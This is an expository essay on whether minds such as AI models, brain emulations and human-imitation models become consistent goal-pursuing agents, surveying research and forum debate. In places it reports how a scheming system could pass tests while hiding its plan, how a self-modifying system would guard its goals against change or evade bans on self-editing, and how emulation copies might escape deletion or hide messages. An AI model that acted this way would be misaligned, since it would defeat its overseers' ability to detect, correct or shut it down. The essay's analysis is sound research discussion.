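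Results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors, and on easy questions their remaining errors became more consistent. On the hardest questions, error incoherence stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Making these models larger reduced bias faster than variance. The researchers interpret this to mean that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to follow it reliably over many steps.

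Averaging several attempts made errors more consistent. It divides the variance by the number of attempts and leaves the bias unchanged. In the example above, averaging four attempts would cut the variance from 0.12 to 0.03 and the error incoherence from 0.75 to 0.43. But a system that acts in the world often can't average its attempts, because it can't take back the first one. The woman in the 20-step plan has the same problem when she can't undo a lapse.

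Hägele and colleagues take their results as evidence that future AI failures will resemble industrial accidents, and as evidence against failures in which an AI steadily pursues a goal nobody trained into it. Their example of such an accident is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They still worry about AI that consistently pursues a badly chosen goal because its developers trained it to.

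### Whether error incoherence is about goals

The paper drew sharp criticism on LessWrong, a forum with many writers on AI risk. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a user called RobertM objects that the measure has little to do with what people usually mean by coherence. A model with tiny variance and even smaller bias would almost always be right, yet its error incoherence would be close to 1, while a broken model that gave the same wrong answer to everything would score 0.

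Alexander's blue-minimizing robot illustrates the objection. If its task is to reduce the amount of blue, it makes the same mistake every time it visits the hologram room, so its error incoherence is 0. A cunning planner determined to protect the hologram would also score 0, which means the measure can't distinguish a fixed reflex from a consistently pursued goal.

RobertM also thinks the paper's summary gives too much weight to cases where larger models made more variable errors. In Gemma 3, another family of models, larger models made more consistent errors on four of five groups of general-knowledge questions, and slightly more variable errors only on the hardest group. He dismisses the experiment with the imitated program because he thinks the small models missed the target for lack of ability, which is different from being able to reach it but pursuing a different goal.

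Other critics focus on the finding about longer reasoning, which RobertM largely accepts. The questions themselves may explain it, since a short argument may support only one plausible answer while a long one can support several, whoever is reasoning. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out. *The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes* proposes instead that models lose track of information from earlier in a long text, much as people forget why they came into a room. That would be a fault of attention or memory, and little evidence of whether the model had a stable goal. This explanation is reasonable, but it is only a prediction so far.

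One of the researchers conceded in the discussion that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, and said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The revised paper uses the term "error incoherence" instead. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for parts of the accompanying blog post, which he called sloppy, but defended the research. He agrees that more capable models will be better at reaching the outcomes their developers train them for, but asks what their remaining failures will look like. If a model's unwanted behaviour differs from one run to the next, he argues, its copies are less likely to work steadily towards the same bad end. He also trusts measured trends more than thought experiments as a guide to superintelligent systems.

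Critics complained that the paper does not account for a system that deceives its developers. Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a system would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody wanted. That is true only if the tests include the situations in which it would misbehave. If a scheming system tries to answer every test question correctly, its scheming adds nothing to the measured bias, and its few unintended mistakes might be random. Its error incoherence would then be high even though it was following a plan.

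The two sides also disagree about how surprising it would be for training to produce a consistent optimiser. Hägele and colleagues pointed out that only a tiny fraction of all possible systems that change over time optimise one fixed objective. RobertM replied in a post that systems that produce grammatical English are also rare, yet training regularly produces them. Sohl-Dickstein accepted the comparison and said his point was that any such property takes work to instil. But AI companies are working hard to build systems that complete long tasks, so the rarity of optimisers among all possible systems is weak evidence about what that work will produce.

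These experiments are therefore decent evidence that some AI models fail less predictably when they work for longer. They are much weaker evidence that the models have no lasting goals, and weaker still about an emulation, which would copy a brain's structure, whereas a language model only learns from what people write. An emulation would be very like a person, however, and researchers could run a similar experiment on it by restarting it from one saved state as often as they liked, which they can't do with a living person. Varied mistakes wouldn't show that it had no plan, because good strategists also change their methods when something goes wrong. The researchers would learn more by blocking its usual route to a goal in each run and seeing whether it found another.

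## Whether an emulation would become more agent-like over time

According to the fourth premise, an emulation that starts as a non-agent in the strict sense stays one, whatever happens to it later. People stay inconsistent all their lives, but an emulation might not, because it could be changed in ways that a person can't. Anyone with enough computers could copy it a thousand times, alter each copy and keep the best one.

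Even if an emulation would become more agent-like over time, that might not settle much, because it could become far more single-minded than any human and still not maximise one fixed utility function in every context. How far it would move towards strict agency matters as much as whether it would reach it. Nobody has an emulation to observe, so the evidence comes from people, animals and organisations, and much of the case on each side is argument alone.

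### Omohundro's argument

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave the standard reason for expecting minds to become more consistent. He had in mind any AI system that pursues a goal and can change its own software or hardware. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argues roughly as follows:

1. When a system changes itself, it affects everything it does afterwards. An improvement pays off again and again, while a change that accidentally alters its goal does lasting damage by its present standards.
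2. The system therefore has reason to study itself closely and to make its goals explicit before it changes anything.
3. Goals conflict. A robot that wants to play both chess and checkers has to decide which to play now, and a utility function gives it a way to weigh them.
4. A system whose choices fit no utility function can waste its resources, as someone with circular preferences does.
5. The system will therefore remove any inconsistency that isn't too expensive to remove, and will then protect its utility function from change.

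Rivals add to the pressure to become consistent, because they can profit from an inconsistency by running a money pump. But markets and natural selection act only on weaknesses that somebody is already exploiting. A system that can inspect itself can look for every possible weakness in advance, so Omohundro expects it to become more consistent than people have.

He allows three exceptions to the last step. A utility function might refer to its own contents, so that changing it is the best way to satisfy it. It might take up so much storage that deleting unused parts is worthwhile. And a system might gain by giving itself a real desire for revenge and letting others see it, so that they are afraid to harm it. The revenge case may be more plausible for emulations than for other software. In *The Age of Em*, a book about a society of emulations, the economist Robin Hanson suggests that they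 could read the surface of each other's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states. An emulation that had made itself vengeful might then be able to prove that its desire for revenge was real.

Omohundro's talk offers little observed evidence, though it mentions that self-improvement for humans was an $8 billion industry. *AI prediction case study 5* replies that plenty of people don't want to improve themselves in his sense, and that many reject high-powered careers, which should count against his argument. Applying the argument to emulations requires assuming that ordinary people would develop these drives if they became much more capable. This is possible, but the case study finds no real evidence for it in his work. Sales of self-help books also don't show that people become more consistent when they try to change, only that they want to change.

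### Bales and Thornley on exploitation

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, breaks the argument about exploitation into three claims:

- **Exploitability:** anyone who violates an axiom of expected utility theory would accept some series of trades that leads to a certain loss.
- **Avoidance:** sufficiently advanced AI won't be open to such trades.
- **Informativeness:** knowing that an AI system maximises expected utility helps people predict what it will do.

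He rejects all three, but thinks that a weaker argument survives.

The argument from exploitability fails for continuity, the axiom that rules out outcomes so bad that no odds could make them worth risking. Suppose a mother would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk to her child's life, and the same to avoid a risk of 1%, or of one in a billion. She violates continuity, and a trader could keep selling her protection against smaller and smaller risks. But each penny buys her a reduction in risk that she wants, so she hasn't accepted a certain loss.

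Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, attacks the case for completeness, the axiom that a chooser can compare any two options. Suppose the woman with the job interview ends up with two offers, one near her parents and one abroad, and can't rank them. If she were indifferent, an extra $500 from the local firm would settle the matter. It doesn't, so she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. A trader might try to exploit it:

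1. She holds the local offer with the extra $500. She swaps it for the job abroad, which she doesn't consider worse.
2. She swaps the job abroad for the local offer without the $500, which she doesn't consider worse than the job abroad.

She has now lost $500 for nothing. But her preferences didn't force her to make both swaps. She can avoid this loss by never choosing an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. After giving up the local job with the $500, she refuses the local job without it and goes abroad. Thornley argues that this rule blocks every money pump for completeness and never makes her act against a preference. Thornley assumes that her strict preferences are transitive, that she knows which trades are coming and that she can reason backwards from the last one.

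She still isn't an agent in the strict sense. She may choose the job abroad over the local job with the $500, so a utility function would have to rate the job abroad at least as highly. If nobody had offered her the $500, she might have chosen the local job over the job abroad, so the function would also have to rate the local job alone at least as highly as the job abroad. It would then rate the local job alone at least as highly as the local job with the $500, although she prefers more money.

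The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money pumps for all the other axioms in 2022, but Thornley points out that those for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness. Thornley traces the mistake in the AI literature to Omohundro's *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), which he criticises for overlooking both completeness and continuity.

Bales partly disagrees with him. He suspects that an exploitability argument for completeness works if the purpose is only to model how a system behaves. An emulation might also find Thornley's rule harder to follow than a person would, because the rule depends on remembering what one has turned down. If someone restored the woman from a state saved before the first swap, she would have the job abroad but no memory of the $500, and might well make the second swap.

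### Whether consistency is worth the cost

An emulation could have exploitable preferences and never suffer for it. Bales notes that a would-be exploiter has to know the victim's preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the right things to trade. Fraudsters and bullies mostly use false information or threats, which also work on victims whose preferences are perfectly consistent.

Achieving consistency takes effort that could go into something more useful, such as learning how the stock market works. Exact maximisation also takes an impractical amount of computation if the chooser distinguishes many possible states of the world, so a real mind could at best approximate it.

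Some successful organisations seem to manage without consistent preferences. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Democracies can cycle in a similar way as governments change. Bales also mentions research suggesting that many animals come closer than people to satisfying the axioms, so greater intelligence need not bring greater consistency. He doesn't treat any of this as decisive. The voting examples show that organisations can survive with procedures that allow circular preferences, but not how often such preferences occur or how much harm they do.

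An emulation might be easier to exploit than a company board. In *The Age of Em*, most emulations worry that someone will steal a copy of their minds. A thief could offer the copy thousands of different trades, restarting it after each, until one worked, and then offer that trade to the original. Bales says in a note that access to a system's source code might make some kinds of exploitation more likely. This risk would give an emulation a stronger reason than people have to fix its inconsistencies. But the thief could also rehearse lies and threats on the copy, and being consistent would not protect the original from those.

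Saying that a system maximises some utility function is uninformative unless we limit what the function can cover, because otherwise some utility function fits any behaviour. We can still claim that the threat of exploitation pushes a system towards maximising expected utility, most of all in situations it meets often or where somebody is likely to exploit it. This fits the trading experiments by Chu and Chu, in which people reversed their preferences less often when doing so cost them money. An emulation that traded for a living might therefore become very consistent about prices, while its everyday choices, such as whether to take the bus, still depended on how tired it felt.

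### Editing a copied brain

People can't change their brains directly, but emulations might. Carl Shulman, who wrote about emulations as a visiting fellow at MIRI, describes how this could work without anyone understanding the brain. The procedure in Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, amounts to this:

1. Save the emulation's current state.
2. Make thousands or millions of copies and treat each one differently. Some get a new kind of teaching, while others run on software altered to mimic a drug, brain surgery or a genetic change.
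3. Test how well each copy performs.
4. Use the best as the starting point for the next round, and delete the rest.

Shulman expects most changes to the software to leave a copy impaired or mentally ill. Experimenters can recover from these failures by restarting from the saved state, although this doesn't help the copies they delete.

An emulation might welcome an edit that made it lapse less often. In the 20-step plan that any lapse would ruin, halving the 10% chance of a lapse at each step would raise the chance of success from 12% to 36%. But fewer lapses would only make the emulation better at carrying out whatever it wanted. It could still reliably pursue one goal at work and a conflicting one at home.

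In *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, Hanson explains why brains may be hard to redesign. A programmer with a new task can write a separate program for it. Evolution could not start from scratch for each new ability, because brain tissue is bulky and uses a lot of energy. It had to grow more tissue, delete something old or organise what was already there more efficiently. Hanson thinks that over a very long time this produced minds that are better integrated than software but less modular. Their parts are all densely connected, and they don't separate memory from processing or learning from doing. In *The Age of Em*, he therefore expects people to find a limited set of useful tweaks to emulations but no way to reorganise them more deeply.

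Hanson's account fits what neuroscientists have observed about the reuse of brain areas, but his explanation of how brains came to be this way is a hypothesis. He suggests testing it on code that programs write. If he is right, that code should be more modular and less well organised than code people write, and should become hard to modify sooner. He hadn't found data to check the whole prediction.

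Trial and error can get around some of this difficulty, since an experimenter doesn't have to know why a tweak works. Suppose she tries 10,000 tweaks, of which about ten reduce lapses. If her test passes those ten but also passes 1% of the others by luck, about 110 will pass, and fewer than one in ten of them will be real improvements. A second test would cut the 110 to about 11, nearly all of them real improvements. But a good test of whether someone lapses takes days or weeks, and a copy could pass it after losing something nobody thought to test for, such as affection for its children.

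An emulation could also become more reliable without being edited. People already use calendars and alarms, and Hanson expects ordinary software to handle details while brains deal with the bigger picture. An emulation with a scheduling program that interrupted it whenever it strayed from a plan might lapse much less often, even if its brain stayed just as distractible. So locking an emulation's code might not prevent this kind of change. Omohundro similarly thinks AI systems would get around a ban on self-editing by building other programs to do what they couldn't.

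### Whether the planning part would purge the rest

A stronger claim about self-editing is that if a mind is even partly goal-directed, that part will gradually remove everything else. The argument is that the woman's ability to plan could lead her to edit out her habit of going out whenever a friend rings, but the habit could never lead her to edit out her ability to plan. Over many rounds of editing, most changes would therefore remove habits like this one rather than the ability to plan.

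This is persuasive for habits that people already regret. In a comment on Anna Salamon's *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options*, Steven Byrnes agrees that desires a person endorses are well placed to suppress desires they disown. But he doubts the broader claim that even a weak concern for the distant future would eventually suppress a strong concern for acting well now. A smart agent plans its edits to itself and judges each plan by what it currently cares about. If the woman cares about being honest, a plan to stop caring about honesty will look bad to her, however much it might help her career.

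Someone suggested to Byrnes that long reflection would favour goals about the future state of the world over honesty and kindness, which are vaguer and start to seem incoherent when examined closely. He wasn't convinced. People's ideas about a good future can be just as vague, and nobody has observed a mind reflect for long enough to find out.

Even an edit that only removes a contradiction can look like a loss beforehand. Bales gives the example of a system that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and that designs a successor without this circular preference. The successor might prefer A to C, and would then pay to swap C for A. But the original prefers C to A, so it would see the successor as spending money to make things worse. An emulation that removed a circle from its own preferences would likewise have to give up a preference it held at the time.

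The planning part may also depend on the parts it is supposed to remove. Byrnes suspects that people do almost nothing unless it feels rewarding right away, and that long-term plans work because making and starting them feels rewarding too. For example, someone saving for a house gets approval from friends long before buying one. This is a guess, which he calls a "hot take". If he is right, an emulation that deleted its desire for approval to focus on buying the house might no longer feel like saving.

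An emulation that edited itself would therefore probably remove many of its unwanted lapses and keep most of its values. If an employer did the editing, the emulation's present values would not protect it against changes to those values.

### Other things that minds might grow into

Salamon uses "VNM-agent" (after von Neumann and Morgenstern) to mean an agent with a fixed utility function. People sometimes act like one, as when they calculate expected utilities or seek power to achieve a goal. She asks whether any mind would come to act this way as it got smarter, or whether people happened to discover some simple mathematics and adopted it as a role model. She says she has seen people imitate particular decision theories after someone told them they should.

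She guesses that a mind could follow any of several simple patterns, each of which reinforces itself for a time. Someone who believes in maximising expected utility gets better at it, and someone who believes in living in harmony with nature gets better at that. If so, two emulations with the same powers of self-editing could develop in different directions because the people scanned had admired different things.

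Salamon offers economies as a possible example of a different pattern. An economy can become better at producing what people want without having a fixed utility function, and it can violate the independence axiom. Suppose a town builds whatever attracts the most money. Ann would put $60 towards a park and Ben $50 towards a car park, so the town gets a park. Now suppose a flood is possible, and Ann spends $20 on sandbags to prepare. If no flood comes, she has only $40 left for the park, so the possibility of a flood has led the town to build a car park instead.

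She calls this only a "maybe-example" because she doesn't know of any mathematics that explains how an economy could protect itself against invaders or thieves. But she also doesn't know how a VNM-agent would stop new goals from taking over parts of its mind. Her question remains open, and it weakens the inference that a mind that keeps improving will end up with one utility function.

### How selection could change a population

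A population of emulations can become more agent-like even if no single emulation changes. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, a review of Hanson's book, describes how one upload could become a vast population of fast thinkers. Hanson expects these emulations to be smarter and more rational than biological humans. The reviewer thinks this may well be true but shouldn't be taken for granted.

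The pressure comes from falling wages. As long as an emulation can earn more than it costs to rent a computer, somebody can profit by running another copy. More copies compete for the same work, so wages fall until they barely cover the hardware. Shulman points out that even a small productivity advantage would then determine which emulations could afford to keep running.

Suppose a more disciplined type of emulation makes up 1% of the population, and its numbers grow by a factor 10% larger than everyone else's in each round of copying. After n rounds, its share is

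0.01 × 1.1ⁿ / (0.01 × 1.1ⁿ + 0.99)

| Round | Share of the population |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% |
| 25 | 9.9% |
| 48 | 49.5% |
| 49 | 51.9% |
| 75 | 92.8% |
| 100 | 99.3% |

The type passes half the population in round 49, which would take less than a year if a round took a week. The calculation assumes that copies inherit the advantage and that it stays constant as the type becomes common. If discipline helped only in a fifth of all jobs, the type might fill those jobs and then stop spreading.

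It is less clear that selection would favour discipline or strict agency. Koene (2011), in *Embracing competitive developments*, argues that competition most strongly favours minds with a self-consistent reward mechanism aimed at survival. He adds that some minds will learn to modify their own rewards, and sees signs that people have begun to do so, but he worries that a mind without a fixed purpose could become nihilistic. Employers might prefer an emulation that threw itself into any task it received, because one with a powerful goal of its own might leave, steal or demand better treatment. If employers decided whom to copy, they would copy the first kind more often, and its choices would depend on its employer rather than on a utility function of its own.

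### Superorganisms

Shulman thinks competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (Shulman 2010) compares these groups to social insects.

Much of the advantage comes from deleting copies that don't object. A person's productivity varies with fatigue, boredom and distraction. The group could save an emulation at its most productive, start a copy from that state for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. For longer jobs, the group could have one copy study the material, save that copy and start new ones from it for each part of the work. Shulman suggests this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour. Variation in human performance is well documented, but the size of the gain is his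 estimate.

Whether anyone would agree to deletion depends on their values. Someone might regard it as no worse than forgetting an evening if a copy from the night before carried on. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought that she dies. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as a soldier accepts the risk of death. An emulation that cared only about its own future copies would have reason to make them care about each other, because it would care about all of them equally.

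Such a group could be a more coherent agent than any of its members. Suppose a firm saves the woman's state on a cheerful morning and starts a new copy from it for every journey. Over 100 journeys, the original takes about 80 taxis and 20 buses, while the copies take 100 taxis. A utility function that values punctuality fits all of the copies' journeys but not all of hers. Starting every copy from the same state removes the inconsistency that comes from her moods, but not her sensitivity to the wording of a question, since every copy would react to the wording in the same way.

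Copies could also check each other. One copy working alone completes the 20-step plan 12% of the time. Three copies that vote on each step complete it 57% of the time, and five complete it 84% of the time. But these figures assume that the copies lapse independently. Five copies started from the same saved state and given the same invitation to go out might well all accept it.

Letting the copies live separate lives would make their errors more independent, but it could also make the group less coherent than its members. After a year in different departments, the copies might rank the group's projects differently. Even if each copy's ranking were consistent, the majority could prefer project A to B, B to C, and C to A, as can happen on a company board.

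Shulman proposes to keep an emulation's loyalties from drifting by testing them thoroughly, saving the emulation, and regularly replacing its working copies with fresh ones. A government could staff its army and police this way. He also imagines a war in which striking first would destroy the enemy but also 90% of the attacker's own population. People who care about their own lives would see that as a disaster, but a superorganism made up of such copies could treat the losses as ordinary deletion and rebuild.

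### Hanson's doubts and Bostrom's outsourcers

Hanson, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, thinks the benefits of shared values are smaller than this suggests and the costs higher. In both biology and business, successful groups enforce loyalty on a small scale, within a body or a team, and manage much less of it across a species or a nation. That is an observation about existing groups, which can't reset their members. His other objections concern emulations more directly:

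- A mind's values may not be a small file that someone can keep identical in every copy. As copies adapt to different work, their values may change along with their skills, and finding the differences could be expensive.
- Using only brief copies of one emulation would slow innovation. If copies specialise, there may be no way to merge what they have learned, and a single all-rounder could be worse at every job than a specialist.
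- Evolution has already made people fairly good at working in loyal teams. Making them more loyal might cost them something else, such as mental agility.
- Property, contracts and trade already let people with different values cooperate. An emulation could even agree to the terms of a copy's life before making the copy.

Hanson accepts that workers who do similar jobs might all be copies of one highly trained emulation, and that they would coordinate a little better as a result. He sees no reason for this to spread to a whole civilisation. One reader of his post replied that members of a group needn't share most of their values, as long as each ranked the group's orders above their own wishes. That makes superorganisms easier to imagine, but such a group would be only as coherent as the people who give its orders.

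Nick Bostrom's 2004 paper *The Future of Human Evolution* describes how competition could break minds up instead of uniting them. In this scenario, emulations competing for work start to outsource abilities they used to have themselves, using one module for arithmetic, another for putting thoughts into words and eventually one for managing their own affairs. Those that keep doing everything themselves are less efficient and fall behind. In the end, there may be no complete human-like minds left, only specialised modules that work for each other. Shulman cites the paper's warning that unrestrained competition could largely remove happiness, humour and conscious experience from the future.

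The resulting system might steer the world very effectively even though none of its parts was much of an agent. The first step is familiar, since people already use calculators for arithmetic. Later steps depend on whether anyone can extract useful modules from a brain, and Hanson's account of why brains are so tangled gives some reason to think this would be difficult. But ordinary software could replace more and more of what an emulation does without anyone cutting up the brain, and the result might be similar.

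### Changes that could make an emulation less of an agent

Some changes, such as isolation, would weaken an emulation's ability to pursue goals. If plans feel worthwhile partly because other people approve of them, an emulation with no company might gradually stop making any. Prisoners in long solitary confinement often report apathy and trouble concentrating, which suggests the danger is real, although prison also deprives them of much else. An emulation might have its own copies for company, but nobody knows whether their approval would be an adequate substitute.

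Experience also changes what people want. Two copies of the woman that worked in different cities for ten years could end up with different aims. Each might still be as goal-directed as the original, but a plan that required both of them could fail. Resetting them to a saved state would prevent this, but it would also erase whatever they had learned or decided since. An emulation reset every Friday couldn't continue a project into the following week unless it left itself a note.

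A faster emulation would age mentally in less calendar time. At 1,000 times human speed, it would live through a century in about five weeks. Hanson observes that people become less mentally flexible with age, and compares this with software that becomes harder to change after years of modification. He sees little sign of such decay in the older, evolved systems that people use to learn, so perhaps only the learned part of a mind becomes less flexible. Nobody has observed a mind with 300 years of memories. A very rigid mind might make more consistent choices than a young one, and so come closer to the strict definition of an agent, but be worse at finding another way to reach a goal when its usual method failed.

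Copies that run only for short tasks lose the most agency. A copy that exists for an hour can write a letter or fix a fault, and while doing so it is an agent in the broad sense. But it can't return to an intention next week, and whoever starts and deletes the copies does the long-term planning. The copy may still remember a whole life and want to continue it, and Shulman expects copies that care about themselves to prefer escape to deletion. Such a copy would have an hour to escape or to hide a message where the next copy might find it.

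## Models built from human records instead of brain scans

Nobody can scan a brain well enough to emulate it yet, but engineers already train models on records of what people say and choose. Training adjusts the numbers inside such an imitation model until its outputs resemble the records, and any internal arrangement that achieves this will do. The copying premise therefore doesn't cover imitation models. Replacing a brain neuron by neuron keeps a person's policy because it keeps the causes behind it, whereas training only fits a model to a sample of what the policy produced.

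Like the language model trained on a diary, these models are weakest in new situations. A model fitted to a year of journeys by the woman with the job interview would have little data for predicting what she would do if she won the lottery.

### Predicting a goal and having one

Training can still lead an imitation model to represent what a person wants. Suppose the woman takes a taxi on 80% of mornings. On the other 20% the drivers are on strike, and she rings a friend for a lift. Engineers usually score predictions by negative log probability, where lower is better.

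- A model that ignores strikes and always gives a taxi a probability of 0.8 has an average score of 0.50.
- A model that knows about strikes and gives a probability of 0.95 to whatever she does scores −ln 0.95 = 0.05.

A model could get the better score by memorising a rule about strikes. But she would also find a way round floods, flat tyres and cancelled trains, and her wish to be on time explains all of this behaviour more briefly than a list of rules would. A model with limited capacity will probably predict her better if it represents the wish and works out what she would do to fulfil it.

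The usual objection is that representing a goal is different from having it. A detective can know what a burglar wants without wanting it. The woman's wish to be on time leads her to act, while the model's representation of that wish only makes "taxi" a likely next word. This difference shrinks once someone connects the model to a phone and lets it order the taxi. Similarly, an undercover detective who committed every burglary the burglar would have committed would be just as dangerous to householders while the act lasted.

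One way to tell a pure imitator from an emulation is to look for knowledge that the model has but doesn't use. Suppose the woman being modeled always underestimates the traffic. Someone who wanted to be on time and knew how bad the traffic was would leave earlier. A pure imitator with an accurate traffic forecast would still leave late, because she would. Her emulation would also leave late, but only because it too underestimated the traffic.

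Behaviour alone might never reveal the difference. Block's lookup table is an extreme example. The theorem about world models does not help much either, because it concerns what a capable system knows and leaves open what it wants.

### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, tried to build one model that could predict human choices in any psychology experiment that words can describe. They published a later version of the paper in *Nature* in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. Their training data was a plain-text record of 160 experiments, covering 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices. They started with Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B, left its parameters unchanged, and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the original number. They trained the new parameters to predict each participant's next choice.

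The researchers held back the data from 10% of the participants for testing. They also tested Centaur on experiments that weren't in its training data. The table gives its average scores, calculated the same way as the taxi scores above.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
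| Two-step task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Gambling task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave a probability of about 0.64 to the choice a person made, compared with 0.57 for the specialised models. It outperformed them in all but one of the familiar experiments, though the advantage was modest. On logical reasoning, the typical probability was only 0.19.

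In these tests, Centaur was given each person's earlier choices. In a harder test, Binz and colleagues had it complete whole experiments by itself. In the two-step task, some of its runs looked like pure planning, some like pure model-free learning and others like a mixture, as the human results did. So Centaur can reproduce the variety in a population, but that doesn't make it a copy of anyone in it. Its training also didn't reward winning. If people usually make a bad choice at some point in a game, a Centaur that predicted them perfectly would make that choice as often as they do.

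Some of Centaur's behaviour is very unlike a person's. According to the *Science* news report *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. They could also prompt it to give a reaction time of one millisecond. Bowers concludes that nobody can trust it outside its training data. He compares Centaur and the mind to a digital and an analogue clock, which can show the same time but work differently.

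An emulation would forget the eighth or ninth digit because it would have copies of the circuits that make people forget. Centaur, an imitation, has no such circuits and will forget only where it was trained to.

Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports research suggesting that Centaur was mostly good at memorising patterns. One of the researchers says developers should always test such models on tasks that need the same kind of knowledge but were not used in training. Binz and colleagues ran some tests of this kind, and the results in the table are hard to explain by memorising alone. But the new story and the third option are small changes to familiar tasks.

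Binz and colleagues also found that Centaur's internal activity predicted people's brain activity better than Llama's did, in scans of 94 people doing the two-step task. This is some evidence that Centaur's activity and brain activity share information, but it doesn't establish that Centaur and a brain choose in the same way. A thermometer's readings and a crowd's ice-cream purchases also share information, even though different processes produce them. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly criticises inferring that a model matches people's mental processes because it matches their behaviour.

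### Simulating particular people

Emulation is supposed to reproduce an individual, and *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024, since revised with newer models) provides a closer comparison. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, took a personality test and played five economic games for real money. They repeated the survey questions, test and games two weeks later so that the researchers could see how consistent each person was.

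Park and colleagues simulated each person by giving a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, information about that person and telling it to answer as that person would. They removed survey questions that overlapped substantially with the interview. In the table, the error in the games is the average distance between the simulated and real choices on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the model received | Survey answers it matched | Error in the games |
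|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, politics and similar facts | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| The interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.29 |
| The interview and the survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| For comparison, the same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

Always guessing the most common survey response would give the right answer 59.3% of the time, so basic facts about a person added almost nothing, but the interview added a good deal. A simulation given both agreed with the real person more often than it agreed with a simulation given no personal information.

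An older version of the study became known for a figure of 85%, which *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) still quotes. It means that the simulations matched people's answers 85% as often as people matched their own answers two weeks later, so the simulations got fewer than 85% of the answers right.

Park and colleagues describe two ways the model uses an interview. Sometimes the person has already given the answer while talking about something else. At other times, the model combines what they said with general knowledge. If a woman mentions that she is a full-time student, it can infer that she probably has no supervisor at work. That inference is sensible, but it's not how she herself knows. The model also needs surprisingly little of the interview. After the researchers deleted 80% of each transcript at random, the interview simulations still matched 67.1% of the answers.

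The economic games are more relevant to agency, because players had to act on what they wanted. The extra information didn't help in these games. The simulations did no better than a guess of the average choice, and their choices were too close to the ones that would earn the most money. They could therefore make people look more like the selfish calculators of economics textbooks than they are. A generous player can also have a fixed utility function, so being more selfish isn't quite the same as being closer to strict agency. The results do suggest that people's accounts of themselves leave out much of what motivates them when money is at stake.

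The study did not test long plans. A man may say in an interview that he intends to write a novel, and a simulation of him might describe the plot convincingly. Testing whether the simulation would write the novel or keep putting it off, as he has, would require a task more like the errands that Shallice and Burgess's patients could not manage.

### Whether language models have preferences of their own

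Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Utility Engineering* that ordinary language models have stable preferences, even though each model imitates the writing of a great many people. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. They presented each pair in both orders and counted how often a model chose each option.

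They then tried to fit a utility function to each model's choices. In their version, every outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and some random variation σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ converts the gap in utility into a probability. If x and y have average utilities of 1 and 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x with probability Φ(1), or about 0.84.

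The function fitted the choices of larger models better. If a model chose at random between each pair of three outcomes, its preferences would form a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, a quarter of the time. The largest models' preferences did so less than 1% of the time. The researchers could also estimate the utilities from the models' internal activity. When they asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

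Some of the preferences were alarming. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. GPT-4o also discounted future money hyperbolically, as people tend to, which means that its preference between two payments can reverse as they get closer. Larger models had utilities more similar to one another's, and the researchers suspect this is because the models learned from much the same text.

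The best-known result depends on how the question is asked. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, and again found that it favoured some countries. When they added a neutral option, it chose "no preference" every time. They also found that trivial changes, such as reversing the order of a survey question's answers, often shifted models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

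This is evidence against a single utility function that governs every context, but it doesn't prove that the unequal values were an illusion. A person might sincerely call all lives equal and still give more to charities in some countries than in others. There is similar evidence against a single utility function in people, who rank bets differently when they choose between them than when they price them. An imitation of people would presumably pick up some of this inconsistency, although people's political views seldom depend on whether "strongly agree" is at the top or the bottom of the list.

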